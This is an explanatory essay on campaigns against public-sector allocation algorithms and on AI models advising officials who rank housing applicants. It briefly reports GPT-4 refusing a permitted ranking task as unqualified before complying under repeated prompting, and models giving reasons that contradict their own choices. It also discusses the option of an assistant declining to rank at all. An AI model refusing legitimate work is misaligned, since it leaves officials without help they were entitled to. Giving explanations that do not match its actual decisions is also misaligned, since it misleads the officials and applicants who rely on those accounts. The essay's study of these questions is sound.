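Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied how campaigns against such systems unfold in *The Fall of an Algorithm*. They drew on research articles, three AI incident databases and experts' suggestions to choose 40 cases that covered a range of fields and had enough public documents for a timeline. They stopped adding cases when new ones produced no new themes. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems and were still using the other 16.

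Johnson and colleagues divide a campaign into six phases, which can overlap or repeat. People learn that a system exists or does harm (discovery), gather evidence (diagnosis) and publicise it (dissemination). The system's owners respond to their critics (dialogue) and repair the system, abandon it or leave it alone (decision). If they abandon it, they still have to wind it down and deal with its past decisions (death).

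Arkansas went through most of these phases after it introduced a formula for allocating home care to disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The formula drastically cut some people's hours, and nobody could explain the cut to one of them. Lawyers and journalists took up the issue, state officials resisted, and a state court struck the formula down three years after it was introduced. The state later paid $460,000 to three of the people affected, but hundreds of others got nothing.

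Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems, and few publicly explained why. Johnson and colleagues relied on public material and suspect that financial and other pressures also played a part.

### Boston's school start times

Boston comes closest to being a case where people rejected a good result. In 2017 the school district held a contest to redesign its bus routes, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. The team's program also set new start times for schools. The start times most families prefer are scarce because a limited number of buses can't take every child to school at the same hour.

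The schedule involved no forecast to check, so we can judge it by how well it met the district's aims, which included later starts for teenagers, lower costs and equal treatment of racial groups. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), by the law professor Ellen Goodman, reports that it did well. Under the old schedule, 39 per cent of white pupils started between 8 and 9 a.m., the most popular time, and no other racial group had that as its most common start time. Under the new one, about 54 per cent of every major racial group would have started then. The district also expected to save up to $15 million.

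But the plan changed the start time at 84 per cent of schools, in some cases by two hours or more. Some young children would have gone from a 9:30 start to 7:15. Parents complained about lost sleep, the cost of after-school care and having children on three different bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition. At a school committee meeting, parents carried signs reading "Families over algorithms" and about 80 people testified against the plan.

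The MIT team noticed that most of the critics came from wealthier parts of the city, which suggests that people who had done well under the old schedule were defending it. Yet the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and a group of civil rights lawyers also opposed the plan, arguing that poorer families would find it hardest to adjust. Figures that Superintendent Tommy Chang gave to parents, reported by WGBH (2017), help to explain their opposition. Only 10 per cent of white pupils started before 8 a.m., compared with 31 per cent of Black and 27 per cent of Latino pupils. Under the plan, just under half of the elementary pupils in each group would have started that early. If the earlier figures also refer to elementary pupils, as the context suggests, the plan would have equalised early starts by increasing them for every group.

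On 22 December 2017 Chang withdrew the new times. He wrote in a letter, printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, that the schedule would have met the district's goal but disrupted families more than officials had intended. The district still kept the program's bus routes, which saved $3 million to $5 million a year and apparently caused no comparable uproar.

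In the letter, Chang describes a schedule that achieved its aim but was abandoned because of protests. Chang also concedes that the aim was incomplete, because the schedule gave too little weight to the hardship of a two-hour change in a family's day. Some people doubted that the plan met its stated aims at every school. A teacher quoted in the Dorchester Reporter's *Outcry over start times at BPS meeting in Mattapan* said that her school's new finish time of about 4 p.m. conflicted with the research behind the plan.

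Procedure also mattered, though it is hard to say how much. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) attributes the failure to people feeling excluded. The district had held 17 community meetings and its consultation had reached about 10,000 people, but it had not made clear how the new times would affect them. The Boston Teachers Union published a statement by parents and students who objected to the lack of transparency. Families also had no way to challenge their new times. Goodman thinks better explanation and a right of appeal might have helped, but accepts that too many families may have found the changes unacceptable however the district explained them.

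### A second attempt in San Francisco

Two of the MIT researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, later worked on school start times in San Francisco with Zhen Lian of Yale. According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), they let district leaders explore thousands of nearly optimal schedules, instead of giving them a single best one, and see how each would affect costs and family routines. The district changed the times at all 133 schools in 2021 and saved over $5 million a year. Most of the elementary-school families and staff who answered a survey approved.

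A nearly optimal schedule that families will accept can easily be worth choosing over the best one. If the best schedule has an even chance of being scrapped, one that is safe from protest does more good on average as long as it keeps more than half of the benefit.

San Francisco is weaker evidence for that approach than it looks, because California was about to require later start times and the city could not have kept its old schedule for long. INFORMS, which published the researchers' study, also has an interest in promoting it. The new schedule survived, but families tolerated it more than they welcomed it. A survey summarised by Georgia Tech (2023) found average satisfaction of 3.26 out of 5, where 3 is neutral, with white families at 3.24 and Black families at 2.98.

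### Stanford's first vaccine list

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, the university's hospital system, had 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine for its first round. PBS (2020) reported that it ranked staff with a formula people had written without machine learning. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm* (2020) describes a score from 0 to 3.48 based on age, the prevalence of COVID-19 and state guidelines. Employees over 65 or under 25 got extra priority.

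Only seven of the doses went to residents and fellows, the doctors in training who were treating COVID-19 patients, although there were about 1,300 residents. Talking Points Memo's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* reports that residents were told they had scored badly because they were young and had no fixed "location" to enter, since they moved between units. In a letter quoted by KQED, the chief residents wrote that senior faculty who had worked from home since March were on the list.

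Nobody seems to have published a measure of the formula's accuracy, but it clearly gave too little weight to exposure at work, and it lacked the information needed to measure residents' exposure. Ziad Obermeyer, who had studied the health programmes that wrongly treated low medical costs as a sign of good health, told Government Technology that Stanford had also asked its algorithm "the wrong question". Deciding whom to vaccinate first was partly a matter of values, since older staff are more likely to die if infected. That risk could justify vaccinating an older nurse before a young doctor, but it hardly justifies vaccinating a professor who works from home before either of them.

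More than 200 residents and fellows protested on 18 December. Stanford apologised, scrapped the formula and asked departments to name the people at highest risk. Its new method put exposure in clinical settings first but still considered age and health. Over 600 residents and fellows had been vaccinated by the following Monday night. The chief residents said leaders had known about the problem for days. The chief medical officer said the lists had been meant for review but had gone out as if they were final.

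The residents might have complained about any formula that ranked them low, but they were right about this one. Stanford's mistake was easy to miss because it depended on the number of doses. One department head wrote that most residents and fellows were in the first 10,000 places, and that leaders had not realised almost none were in the first 5,000. A lottery for the 5,000 doses among the top 10,000 people would therefore have given doses to at least about 325 residents on average, far more than seven. When Stanford asked departments who was at risk, it reached nearly twice that number within days. The lottery would have reduced the damage from a bad formula, but choosing a better target did more.

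### Nevada's count of at-risk pupils

Nevada still used its model in May 2026, despite years of complaints. The state gives schools extra money for pupils it considers at risk. It used to count every pupil from a low-income family, but now it uses a score from Infinite Campus, a school-records software company. The score uses about 70 pieces of information to predict whether a pupil will graduate on time, according to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a review for the state. Pupils in the lowest fifth of scores count as at risk, unless schools already get money for them as English learners or through special education.

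The number of pupils Nevada counted as needing help fell from 288,000 to about 63,000, according to the Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*. A Hawaii Tribune-Herald story says the AI system had calculated that the state's earlier estimate was far too high. But a rule that always selects the lowest fifth will select about a fifth of pupils however many need help, and the state could have set the cutoff anywhere. Infinite Campus told Education Week (2024) that it wasn't qualified to recommend where a state should set the cutoff, yet Nevada adopted the percentiles the company had laid out.

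Schools received $3,137 on top of the base amount for each of the 63,000 pupils, or $198.7 million in all. Spread over the 288,000 pupils in the old count, the same money would have come to about $690 each. Concentrating the money does more good only if schools achieve more with $3,137 for one pupil than with $690 for each of four or five, and a prediction of graduation doesn't measure that.

Tanner and colleagues found that 60 per cent of at-risk pupils were at the lowest level in English, compared with 26 per cent of other pupils, so the score does identify pupils who are struggling. But the review assumed, without testing, that the score predicted graduation accurately. It also did not measure what the extra money achieved, the same gap that made Wisconsin's early-warning system hard to judge.

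Schools that lost money objected, but so did people with no budget at stake. A school finance researcher told Education Week that the public has to understand a funding formula to support it. The teachers' union pointed out that lawmakers had promised a more transparent formula but delivered a proprietary one. New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* objects to the target itself, because the state had moved away from supporting pupils in poverty although their needs hadn't changed.

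The most telling complaint is about pupils who lose their at-risk status. Of the 63,047 pupils counted in 2022–23, 27 per cent lost it a year later because their score changed. Under direct certification, which covers children whose families receive certain kinds of public assistance, 12 per cent would have lost it because their eligibility changed. *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage*, by the advocacy group Educate Nevada Now, argues that the model punishes success, because pupils who improve lose the money that helped them. Some of these pupils probably did improve, but others may have had scores that fluctuated around the cutoff, or rose above it only because other pupils did worse.

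Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, had a net loss of only 49 of its 53,670 at-risk pupils, while Washoe County lost 36 per cent of its 5,057. Even if every score is correct, a district that loses a third of its extra funding in a year can't easily keep the tutors it has hired.

The state's Commission on School Funding was due to discuss the model again in May 2026. According to the Nevada Department of Education's *2025 Session Board Impacts* (2025), a new measure could not take effect before the 2026–27 school year. In November 2026 officials were proposing changes to the wider formula to steady the funding of districts with falling enrolment, as reported by Hernandez (2026), in *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?*

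### Austria's scoring of jobseekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to sort unemployed people by their predicted chances of finding work. One group had at least a 66 per cent chance of a short spell of work within seven months. Another had less than a 25 per cent chance of a longer spell within two years. The AMS meant to concentrate its expensive training on the people in between, reasoning that the first group would manage without it and the second would gain little from it. It said the model was roughly 80 to 85 per cent accurate.

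That figure measures how well the model forecast employment, not whether people in the middle would gain most from training. Critics, including the researcher Doris Allhutter and her colleagues, objected that the model lowered the scores of women, older people and people with disabilities. It counted caring responsibilities against women but not against men. The AMS replied that the model described discrimination in the labour market and didn't cause it. That may be true of the forecast, but a woman who loses a training place because employers discriminate against her is harmed by both the discrimination and the lost training.

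The system stopped on legal grounds. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority ruled that the AMS lacked a proper legal basis for it and barred its use from the start of 2021, when it was due to go nationwide. A federal court overturned the ban that December. In December 2023 the country's highest administrative court set that decision aside and sent the case back because the lower court had not properly examined how much the scores would determine advisers' decisions. The EU's Court of Justice had raised the same question about SCHUFA's credit scores two weeks earlier.

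Advisers kept allocating training by their own judgement. A more accurate model would not have fixed the legal defect, just as more accurate bank checks would not have given South Africa's grant applicants a way to submit new evidence. In Arkansas, too, the court objected to how the state had adopted its formula.

### The VI-SPDAT questionnaire

The case most like the invented city's is the VI-SPDAT, the widely used housing questionnaire with the hour-long interview. It adds up points for things like illness, time on the street and contact with the police. A single adult who scored 8 or more generally got a referral for permanent supportive housing, while one who scored below 4 might get no housing help.

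Molly Brown and colleagues tested the questionnaire in 2018 on records from a county in the American Midwest. A person's score could vary considerably between occasions or interviewers, and the scores poorly predicted who would return to homelessness services. A 2019 analysis by the consultancy C4 Innovations found that people of colour tended to score lower than white people, and so were less likely to qualify for the most intensive help. One possible reason is that people who distrust officials are less willing to tell a stranger about drug use or time in jail.

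In December 2020 Iain De Jong, who had led the questionnaire's development, called for communities to phase it out. People had also complained about its intrusive questions, but the evidence against its results would have justified dropping it even without those complaints.

Communities replaced it in different ways, and many still rank people. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, switched in 2020 to a model that uses administrative records to predict events such as jail bookings and psychiatric hospital stays. Applicants no longer have to answer the intrusive questions, but they have less say in what the county knows about them.

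### Child-welfare tools in Illinois, Oregon and Pittsburgh

A child-welfare risk tool mainly allocates investigators' time. An investigation is a threat to many parents, so those with high scores are the most likely to object. Saxena and Guha (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* that agencies face severe criticism both for removing children and for failing to protect them, which pressures agencies to adopt such tools.

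Illinois used a program called Rapid Safety Feedback from 2015 to 2017 to identify children at risk of death or serious injury. In December 2017 the Chicago Tribune reported that the program had given more than 4,100 children at least a 90 per cent chance of such harm. If those figures had been right, about 3,700 of the children would have been killed or seriously injured. Meanwhile, children died with little warning from the program. Caseworkers found the alerts alarming, but the head of the state's child-welfare department ended the program's use because it was not predicting the bad cases.

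Oregon's tool helped hotline staff decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Johnson and colleagues report that the state decided to end its four-year use of the tool two weeks after an Associated Press story on such tools. An Oregon senator had contacted the department to ask about racial bias. The department told staff the change was meant to reduce disparities in which families it investigated, and it replaced the tool with a structured checklist. It is unclear whether the tool was inaccurate or had an unequal effect despite being accurate. The timing suggests publicity mattered at least as much as any new finding about the tool.

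The Associated Press story was mainly about Allegheny County, whose Family Screening Tool had partly inspired Oregon's. Since 2016, the county's hotline staff have seen a score from 1 to 20 that reflects the chance that a child will be placed in foster care within two years. A randomly chosen child who was later removed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not about three times in four. The score is useful but far from certain, and its target is questionable because removal is a decision by the county and its courts, not a direct measure of harm.

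Allegheny County kept its tool. The county had held public meetings while developing it, published an independent ethical review and let outside researchers evaluate the tool. Those steps may have helped the county keep it, but criticism continued. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued that the tool penalises poverty, because it draws on records of public services that richer families seldom use. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that the tool disproportionately flagged Black children in its early years. In 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against parents with disabilities.

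A tool can also stay in use without any such openness. Jordan uses an algorithm to decide which poor families receive cash, and its officials have refused to release the poverty indicators the algorithm uses. Johnson and colleagues found that Jordan was still using it in 2024, despite a campaign against it.

### How many correct results people rejected

Seven of these tools stopped, at least for a time.

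| Tool | Main cause | Was the result sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Boston's start times | Protest by families who stood to lose | It met most of its stated aims but ignored much of the disruption |
| Stanford's vaccine list | Wrong target and missing data | No |
| Arkansas's home-care formula | Unlawful process | Disputed |
| Austria's jobseeker scores | Disputed legal basis | Fairly accurate forecasts, but benefit untested |
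| VI-SPDAT | Poor validity | No |
| Illinois's child-safety alerts | Poor validity | No |
| Oregon's hotline tool | Concern about racial disparities | Unclear |

Of the seven cases, only Boston fits, even loosely, the pattern of a public body dropping a correct result because the people who lost out rejected it. Austria is the next closest, but a regulator stopped that system, and critics disputed its purpose as well as how it worked. In three cases, the critics were right that the tool gave bad results. Cost was not the main cause in any of the seven, and Boston gave up a large saving when it dropped its plan.

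A lottery near the cut-off would have made little difference in most of these cases. It could not have supplied a legal basis in Austria or made the VI-SPDAT's scores reliable. Boston's families wanted less disruption, and drawing lots for start times would have disrupted them just as much.

But one in seven is not an estimate of how often people reject accurate tools, because both collections depend largely on the publicity that cases get when somebody complains loudly, sues or finds an error. Suppose complaints lead agencies to drop 20 accurate tools and 20 inaccurate ones, and journalists report on half of the inaccurate ones but only a tenth of the accurate ones. A list compiled from news reports would then contain ten inaccurate tools and two accurate ones.

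The error could also go in the other direction. The press covers a crowd of angry parents but not an agency that tests a useless tool and quietly shelves it. Officials who expect a revolt may never propose an accurate ranking. Many agencies also keep using rankings that rejected applicants resent, and a list of cancellations would leave these out. Johnson and colleagues did include 16 systems that survived, but only ones that people had campaigned against.

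Officials' stated reasons don't help much either. An agency may say it is listening to the community rather than admit that its tool never worked, or it may blame the software for a decision it made for political reasons. Redden and colleagues recommend that governments keep public registers of the automated systems they use. If these registers also recorded each tool's tested accuracy, the complaints against it, and when and why its use ended, researchers could compare how often accurate and inaccurate tools survive similar complaints.

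## What an AI assistant should do when asked to advise on an allocation

An official can now rank households without adopting a tool that would appear in a public register. She can paste 80 files into a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, and ask for a ranked list. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) call this "vibe prioritization", after "vibe coding", in which people let AI write software and barely check it. They tried it on real records from homelessness services in St. Louis.

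### The same model, two different lists

The records held the VI-SPDAT answers of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. Because language models are unreliable at sorting a long list all at once, the researchers showed each model two households at a time and asked which should get transitional housing. They did this for about 40 per cent of the possible pairs. A program then combined the answers into a ranking, giving a household more credit for being chosen over households that were often chosen in other pairs.

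The researchers ran the whole procedure twice with each of two models. The rank correlation between the two runs, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.03 to 0.48. For a city ranking 80 households, and assuming bell-curve scores, correlations in that range would mean that only about five to ten of the top 20 on one list were also in the top 20 on the other, compared with five by chance.

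The rankings also barely matched the two official scores St. Louis used. The VI-SPDAT has serious faults, so disagreeing with it doesn't prove a ranking wrong. But the models were also worse at predicting what caseworkers had done. Given a single adult who had received intensive help and another who hadn't, the VI-SPDAT ranked the first higher 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent for one model and 52 per cent for the other. For families and young people, no score or model did much better than chance. Unanswered questions helped move some households up or down the rankings, and the answers that mattered varied from run to run.

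A year later, the same team got much steadier results from one of the same models on the same records. In *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), they asked the models specifically which household was more likely to need homelessness services again within two years, even if it got help now. They also asked for a short reason with each answer, which they found made the answers more consistent.

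They compared two runs using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of all pairs. It was between 0.85 and 0.93. The 80 households form 3,160 pairs, so two runs would order roughly 110 to 240 of them differently and share about 18 or 19 of the top 20 households. The 2025 study used a different rank correlation, which usually gives higher values than τ, so the improvement is real. Several things changed at once, and nobody has tested how much of the gain came from defining the target.

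### Going round in circles

A model can make the same judgements in two runs even if those judgements are inconsistent with each other. Suppose it prefers Household A to Household B because A has slept rough for longer, B to C because a flat would help B more, and C to A because C is more likely to keep the flat. Each choice is defensible, but no ranking of the three households is consistent with all three choices.

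Statisticians call this a circular triad. The coefficient of consistency, ζ, measures how common such triads are:

ζ = 1 − T/T_max

Here T is the number of circular triads and T_max is the largest number possible. With only three households, T_max is 1, so the example scores 0. Eighty households form 82,160 trios, of which at most 21,320 can be circular. A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would make about a quarter of the trios circular and score close to 0.

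The models scored between 0.79 and 0.93, which for 80 households means about 1,500 to 4,500 circular trios. The program that combines the comparisons has to break each circle, and a household's rank can depend on how it does so.

The model with the most stable rankings doesn't always have the highest ζ. Pokharel and colleagues found that Qwen gave the most stable rankings on all four sets of records they tried, but had the lowest ζ on three of them. As a quick check before ranking everyone, they suggest comparing every pair among about 30 households and counting the circles. Collecting more comparisons won't help if there are many circles, but it probably will if there are few and two full runs still disagree.

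Neither measure shows that a ranking is right. Alphabetical order would score perfectly on both, and so would a model with a consistent bias. Because the records were confidential, both studies used models small enough to run on the researchers' own machines, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Today's leading models are far more capable and probably more consistent, but an official should check their consistency on her own data.

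### What models count as fair

In another part of the 2025 study, Pokharel and colleagues gave larger models, including GPT-4, ten published pairs of households. When the models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, each model was consistent in its choices. GPT-3.5 nearly always chose the household at higher risk, while the others leaned towards the one with better prospects. Two cities could therefore give the same data to different assistants and end up with opposite priorities, without either city having decided whom to put first.

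Newer models also have leanings. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 208 medical dilemmas in which both options were defensible. The models tended to favour sharing resources equally over giving priority to need. They leaned towards justice when a committee was deciding, but towards the patient's welfare when a clinician was. The researchers classified each case by who was deciding, so other differences between the cases may explain part of this. Still, a housing board and a caseworker might get different advice about the same 80 households.

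*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models' judgements of fairness with those of 150 people. Each participant played a pirate who had received part of a treasure and had to say whether the share was acceptable or whether to swap it for someone else's. The models were stricter than people. When participants could see only their own share, people accepted it 80 per cent of the time in the cases compared, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra accepted it 33 per cent of the time. Most models were more likely than people to approve an envy-free division, in which nobody prefers another person's share, and less likely to approve any other division.

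The framing of the question also affected which standard the models applied. In their written reasoning, three models usually checked whether their share was proportional when they were shown only that share, but focused mainly on their own gain when offered a swap.

These judgements were about one's own share of a treasure, in a game that left out need and merit, so they are weak evidence of how a model would allocate flats to other people. They are a better reason not to use a model instead of asking applicants what they think. There may also be no single human view for a model to match. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) notes that people's answers about who should get a kidney vary widely and are unstable.

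### What officials do with a score

Good advice helps only if officials use it well. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied recordings of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, as they decided which of 207 reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Some teams also saw a risk score from 1 to 20, much like Allegheny County's, but only after reaching a first decision.

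Caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and paid attention to very high or low ones. They found scores in the middle of the scale less useful, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When a score contradicted their decision, they usually explained it away, for example by saying that the tool relied too much on old records. High scores changed only two decisions. The screen also showed what percentage of children at each score were later removed, but the teams never discussed it.

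Scores can still be useful. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score made more foster placements and provided more services for the children at highest risk, but changed little for the others. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment. It may be sensible to use such a score to identify extreme cases. But a housing cut-off often falls among applicants whose scores are unremarkable and close together, where the Douglas County caseworkers found scores least helpful.

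Scores can also change what people are trying to achieve. In the 2022 experiment by Kube and co-authors, 458 people recruited online compared pairs of real homeless households and chose one from each for transitional housing. Some saw only facts about each household, while others also saw its predicted risk of returning to homelessness. Pokharel and colleagues report that the predictions pushed undecided participants towards households with better prospects and made others follow their existing leaning more strongly. The participants weren't officials, but the result suggests that an assistant can change a city's target just by showing predictions alongside the facts.

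Written advice has similar problems. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about food benefits. Those without a chatbot's suggestions got 49 per cent right, and nearly perfect suggestions raised this by 27 percentage points. But wrong suggestions cut accuracy by two-thirds on easy questions. Caseworkers also often rejected correct suggestions, and on hard questions they got only 65 per cent right even when every suggestion was correct. An expert can verify answers about benefit rules, but a caseworker who receives a ranking has no correct answer to check it against.

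Caseworkers know things that aren't in the files. In interviews at a child-welfare agency, Holstein and co-authors (2022) found that how much workers relied on a score depended on what they knew about the family's circumstances and what they believed about the tool. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that language models helped a Canadian agency trace themes through its case notes, but couldn't reliably identify the notes relevant to a family's goals, especially in complex cases. *Automate, Assist, Avoid* (2026) asked Finnish caseworkers which parts of a decision would suit a language model. The same approach suits a housing request, which includes arithmetic, checking records, choosing a target and writing letters.

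### Three kinds of assistant

An official might ask an AI assistant to rank 80 households for 20 supported-housing places and write to the other 60. The assistant could respond in at least three ways.

The assistant could return its best ranking and leave procedure to the city. The official has a legal mandate and knows local law and politics, while the assistant may know nothing about the city beyond the files. She may already have spent a year consulting on the rule, and unwanted advice about lotteries would waste her time. But the request doesn't say what to rank by. If the assistant picks risk or benefit without saying so, it has made the most important choice, and the official may not realise there was one. A bare list also makes household 20 look clearly ahead of household 21, even if the two are nearly tied.

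The assistant could instead bring up lotteries, reasons and appeals without being asked. An official who has never heard of a partial lottery can't ask for one, and a warning about missing shelter records is far easier to act on before the letters go out. But the assistant could end up promoting one procedure, and if thousands of officials use the same model, that procedure could become standard without anyone voting for it. Models that lean towards equal shares might also recommend lotteries too readily, though most of the public dislikes lotteries. And officials will stop reading the ethical advice if a page of it comes with every spreadsheet.

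The assistant could also decline to rank people at all. The St. Louis results support this, since a family shouldn't lose a home because of a model's unstable judgment, and nobody can hold a model accountable for its judgments. GPT-4 at first refused the pairwise task on the ground that it wasn't qualified, but it answered after repeated prompting. If the assistant refused, the city official would still have 20 flats to allocate and would probably use another model or her own impressions, neither of which is likely to be more consistent.

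The assistant should apply the city's rule and refuse to substitute its own impression of who deserves a flat. It should raise issues unasked only if they could change who gets a flat or make a letter untrue. This leaves a short list, most of which an official can deal with in a few minutes.

### Working through the request

The assistant should first ask what the ranking should predict. It can show why this matters with three households from the official's own files whose order changes depending on what is predicted, as it does for A, B and C. Existing policy may already answer the question. American federal policy, for instance, requires homelessness services to consider vulnerability when they set priorities. If the official says only "whoever needs it most", the assistant can interpret that as risk without help, tell the official so, and report how many of the 20 names would change if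 the city ranked by benefit from help instead.

The assistant also has to ask what the scores will be based on. If the city has a tested model or an adopted formula, the assistant should run that instead of judging the files itself. If the city has only the files, the assistant should say that a ranking based on them would be untested. If the city still wants one, the assistant can compare households in pairs, in random order, and report how often its answers form a loop, such as ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A, and how closely two runs agree. Either way, it should list the files with blank answers or contradictory dates before it ranks anyone, so that a caseworker can correct them first.

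Next, the assistant should show how certain the ranking is near the cut-off. It could refit the city's model on different parts of the old records, as Jain and colleagues did, to see which households always land in the top 20. Suppose the first ten always do, the next 20 sometimes do, and those ranked 31 to 80 never do. The Douglas County teams ignored percentages and dismissed middling scores, so a column of probabilities may not help. A plain sentence might help, such as "We can't tell from the data which ten of these 20 households would gain most." Refitting shows only how unstable the model is, so the assistant should add that errors in the records could affect any of the 80 households.

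The assistant can then set out the options for the 20, with the drawbacks of each. If the model's estimates are right, an even draw for the last ten places would reduce the expected successes by about 1.7 per cent. A caseworker could instead review the 20 files, which would take perhaps two days and might correct some errors, but would also let the caseworker's preferences affect the result. The assistant should say that nobody knows whether refused households would accept a draw more readily. Quoting only the small expected loss would make the draw look worthwhile without showing that it has any benefit.

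The assistant should then leave the choice to whoever is accountable for it, who may not be the person typing. An official who manages the waiting list may not have the authority to give up some of the city's expected benefit for the sake of fairness. That decision belongs to the housing board, which voters or a court can hold responsible. The assistant can draft a one-page note for the board covering the target, the uncertainty and the options. The board should decide before it sees any names, so that nobody can choose a rule to favour a particular family.

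If the official asks what the assistant would do, it can answer and give its reasons. But it should carry out any lawful choice the official makes with the same care, including a decision to fill every place by the ranking.

### Letters to the other 60

Suppose the board chooses the partial lottery. Ten of the 60 refused households lost a draw and 50 were never in it, so one letter can't be accurate for both. The mother ranked 45th might receive this:

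> We are sorry that we cannot offer you a place. Eighty eligible households applied for 20 places. A computer model ranked them by how much a place was likely to help, and you came 45th. The first ten households received offers, and we drew lots for the other ten places among those ranked 11 to 30. You were not in the draw. We enclose the record we used, which shows no stays in a shelter or refuge. If that is wrong, please ring us by 14 March and we will correct it and work out your rank again. If your new rank would have put you in the draw, you will have the same one-in-two chance of the next free place.

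Only the board can make the promise in the last sentence, so the assistant should leave it out unless the board has agreed to it. The assistant should also ask whether letters are safe to send, because an enclosed record that mentions a refuge could endanger the mother if her former partner still has access to her post.

Some agencies already give people basic information about automated decisions. Kela, Finland's benefits agency, says it tells people that a decision was automated, where to find out more and how to appeal. It doesn't use machine learning to make these decisions.

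The assistant should draw its reasons for each result from the calculation that produced the ranking, not make them up to fit. Pokharel and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes named one household as their choice and then argued for the other. A letter written that way could give the mother a fluent explanation that doesn't match the actual decision. An official should check a sample of the reasons against the files.

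### Acceptance gained by deception

Suppose the board likes the partial lottery but knows that most people dislike lotteries. It could hold the draw and tell everyone that the ranking had decided. Household 14 loses to household 27 and appeals. The reviewer sees that household 14 ranked higher and concludes that somebody made a mistake. To keep the draw secret, the city would have to deceive the reviewer too, or end appeals.

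The opposite lie, in which the city follows the ranking but tells the 60 that they lost a draw, would leave the mother no reason to check her record, because a mistake in it can't affect a draw. The lie might still seem kinder, because it would spare the 60 the feeling that someone had judged them.

If acceptance matters only for its effects, a lie does no damage while it stays secret, but a city that lies every round is unlikely to keep the secret. If each round carries a 5 per cent risk of exposure, the chance of exposure within 20 rounds is 64 per cent, and applicants would then have good reason to doubt the honest letters as well. If the city owes applicants a fair procedure, the lie breaches that duty even if nobody discovers it, because they have accepted a procedure that the city never used.

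A letter can mislead even if it says nothing false about the rule. For example, "We looked carefully at your circumstances" is untrue if only software read the file, and "You narrowly missed out" is untrue for household 45. An official might also ask the assistant for whichever wording brings the fewest appeals, and that wording might work by hiding the deadline in the fourth paragraph. The assistant can test a letter by asking whether the reader would still accept the decision after learning what the writer knew. Expressing sympathy passes this test, as does openly declining to publish every weight in the model.

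Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, rules out white lies and false impressions created by technically true statements. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits its models from misleading users, including by withholding facts that would change their understanding. These documents describe intended behaviour and don't prove that the models behave that way. Their rules apply most directly to what the assistant tells the official. Both documents forbid an assistant that thinks lotteries are fairer from shuffling ranks 11 to 30 and calling the result a ranking, even though the official would probably never notice.

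An assistant can also create a secret lottery by accident. If two runs would recommend different households for the last one or two flats, an official who runs the model once lets chance decide who gets them. Neither she nor the applicants know this, and nobody has chosen the odds. If the assistant has information showing that its answers vary between runs, it should tell her.

The refusal letters are a harder case because the city makes the statements and the people reading them aren't the assistant's users. Anthropic's document lists, among the standards of a good professional, not deceiving third parties on behalf of the people one works for. The assistant can refuse to write a false sentence and still help with the rest of the letter. If the official wants to say that a caseworker has carefully reviewed every application, when no caseworker has read any of them, the assistant can suggest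 a true statement instead: "No caseworker has read your file yet. If you would like one to, ring this number."
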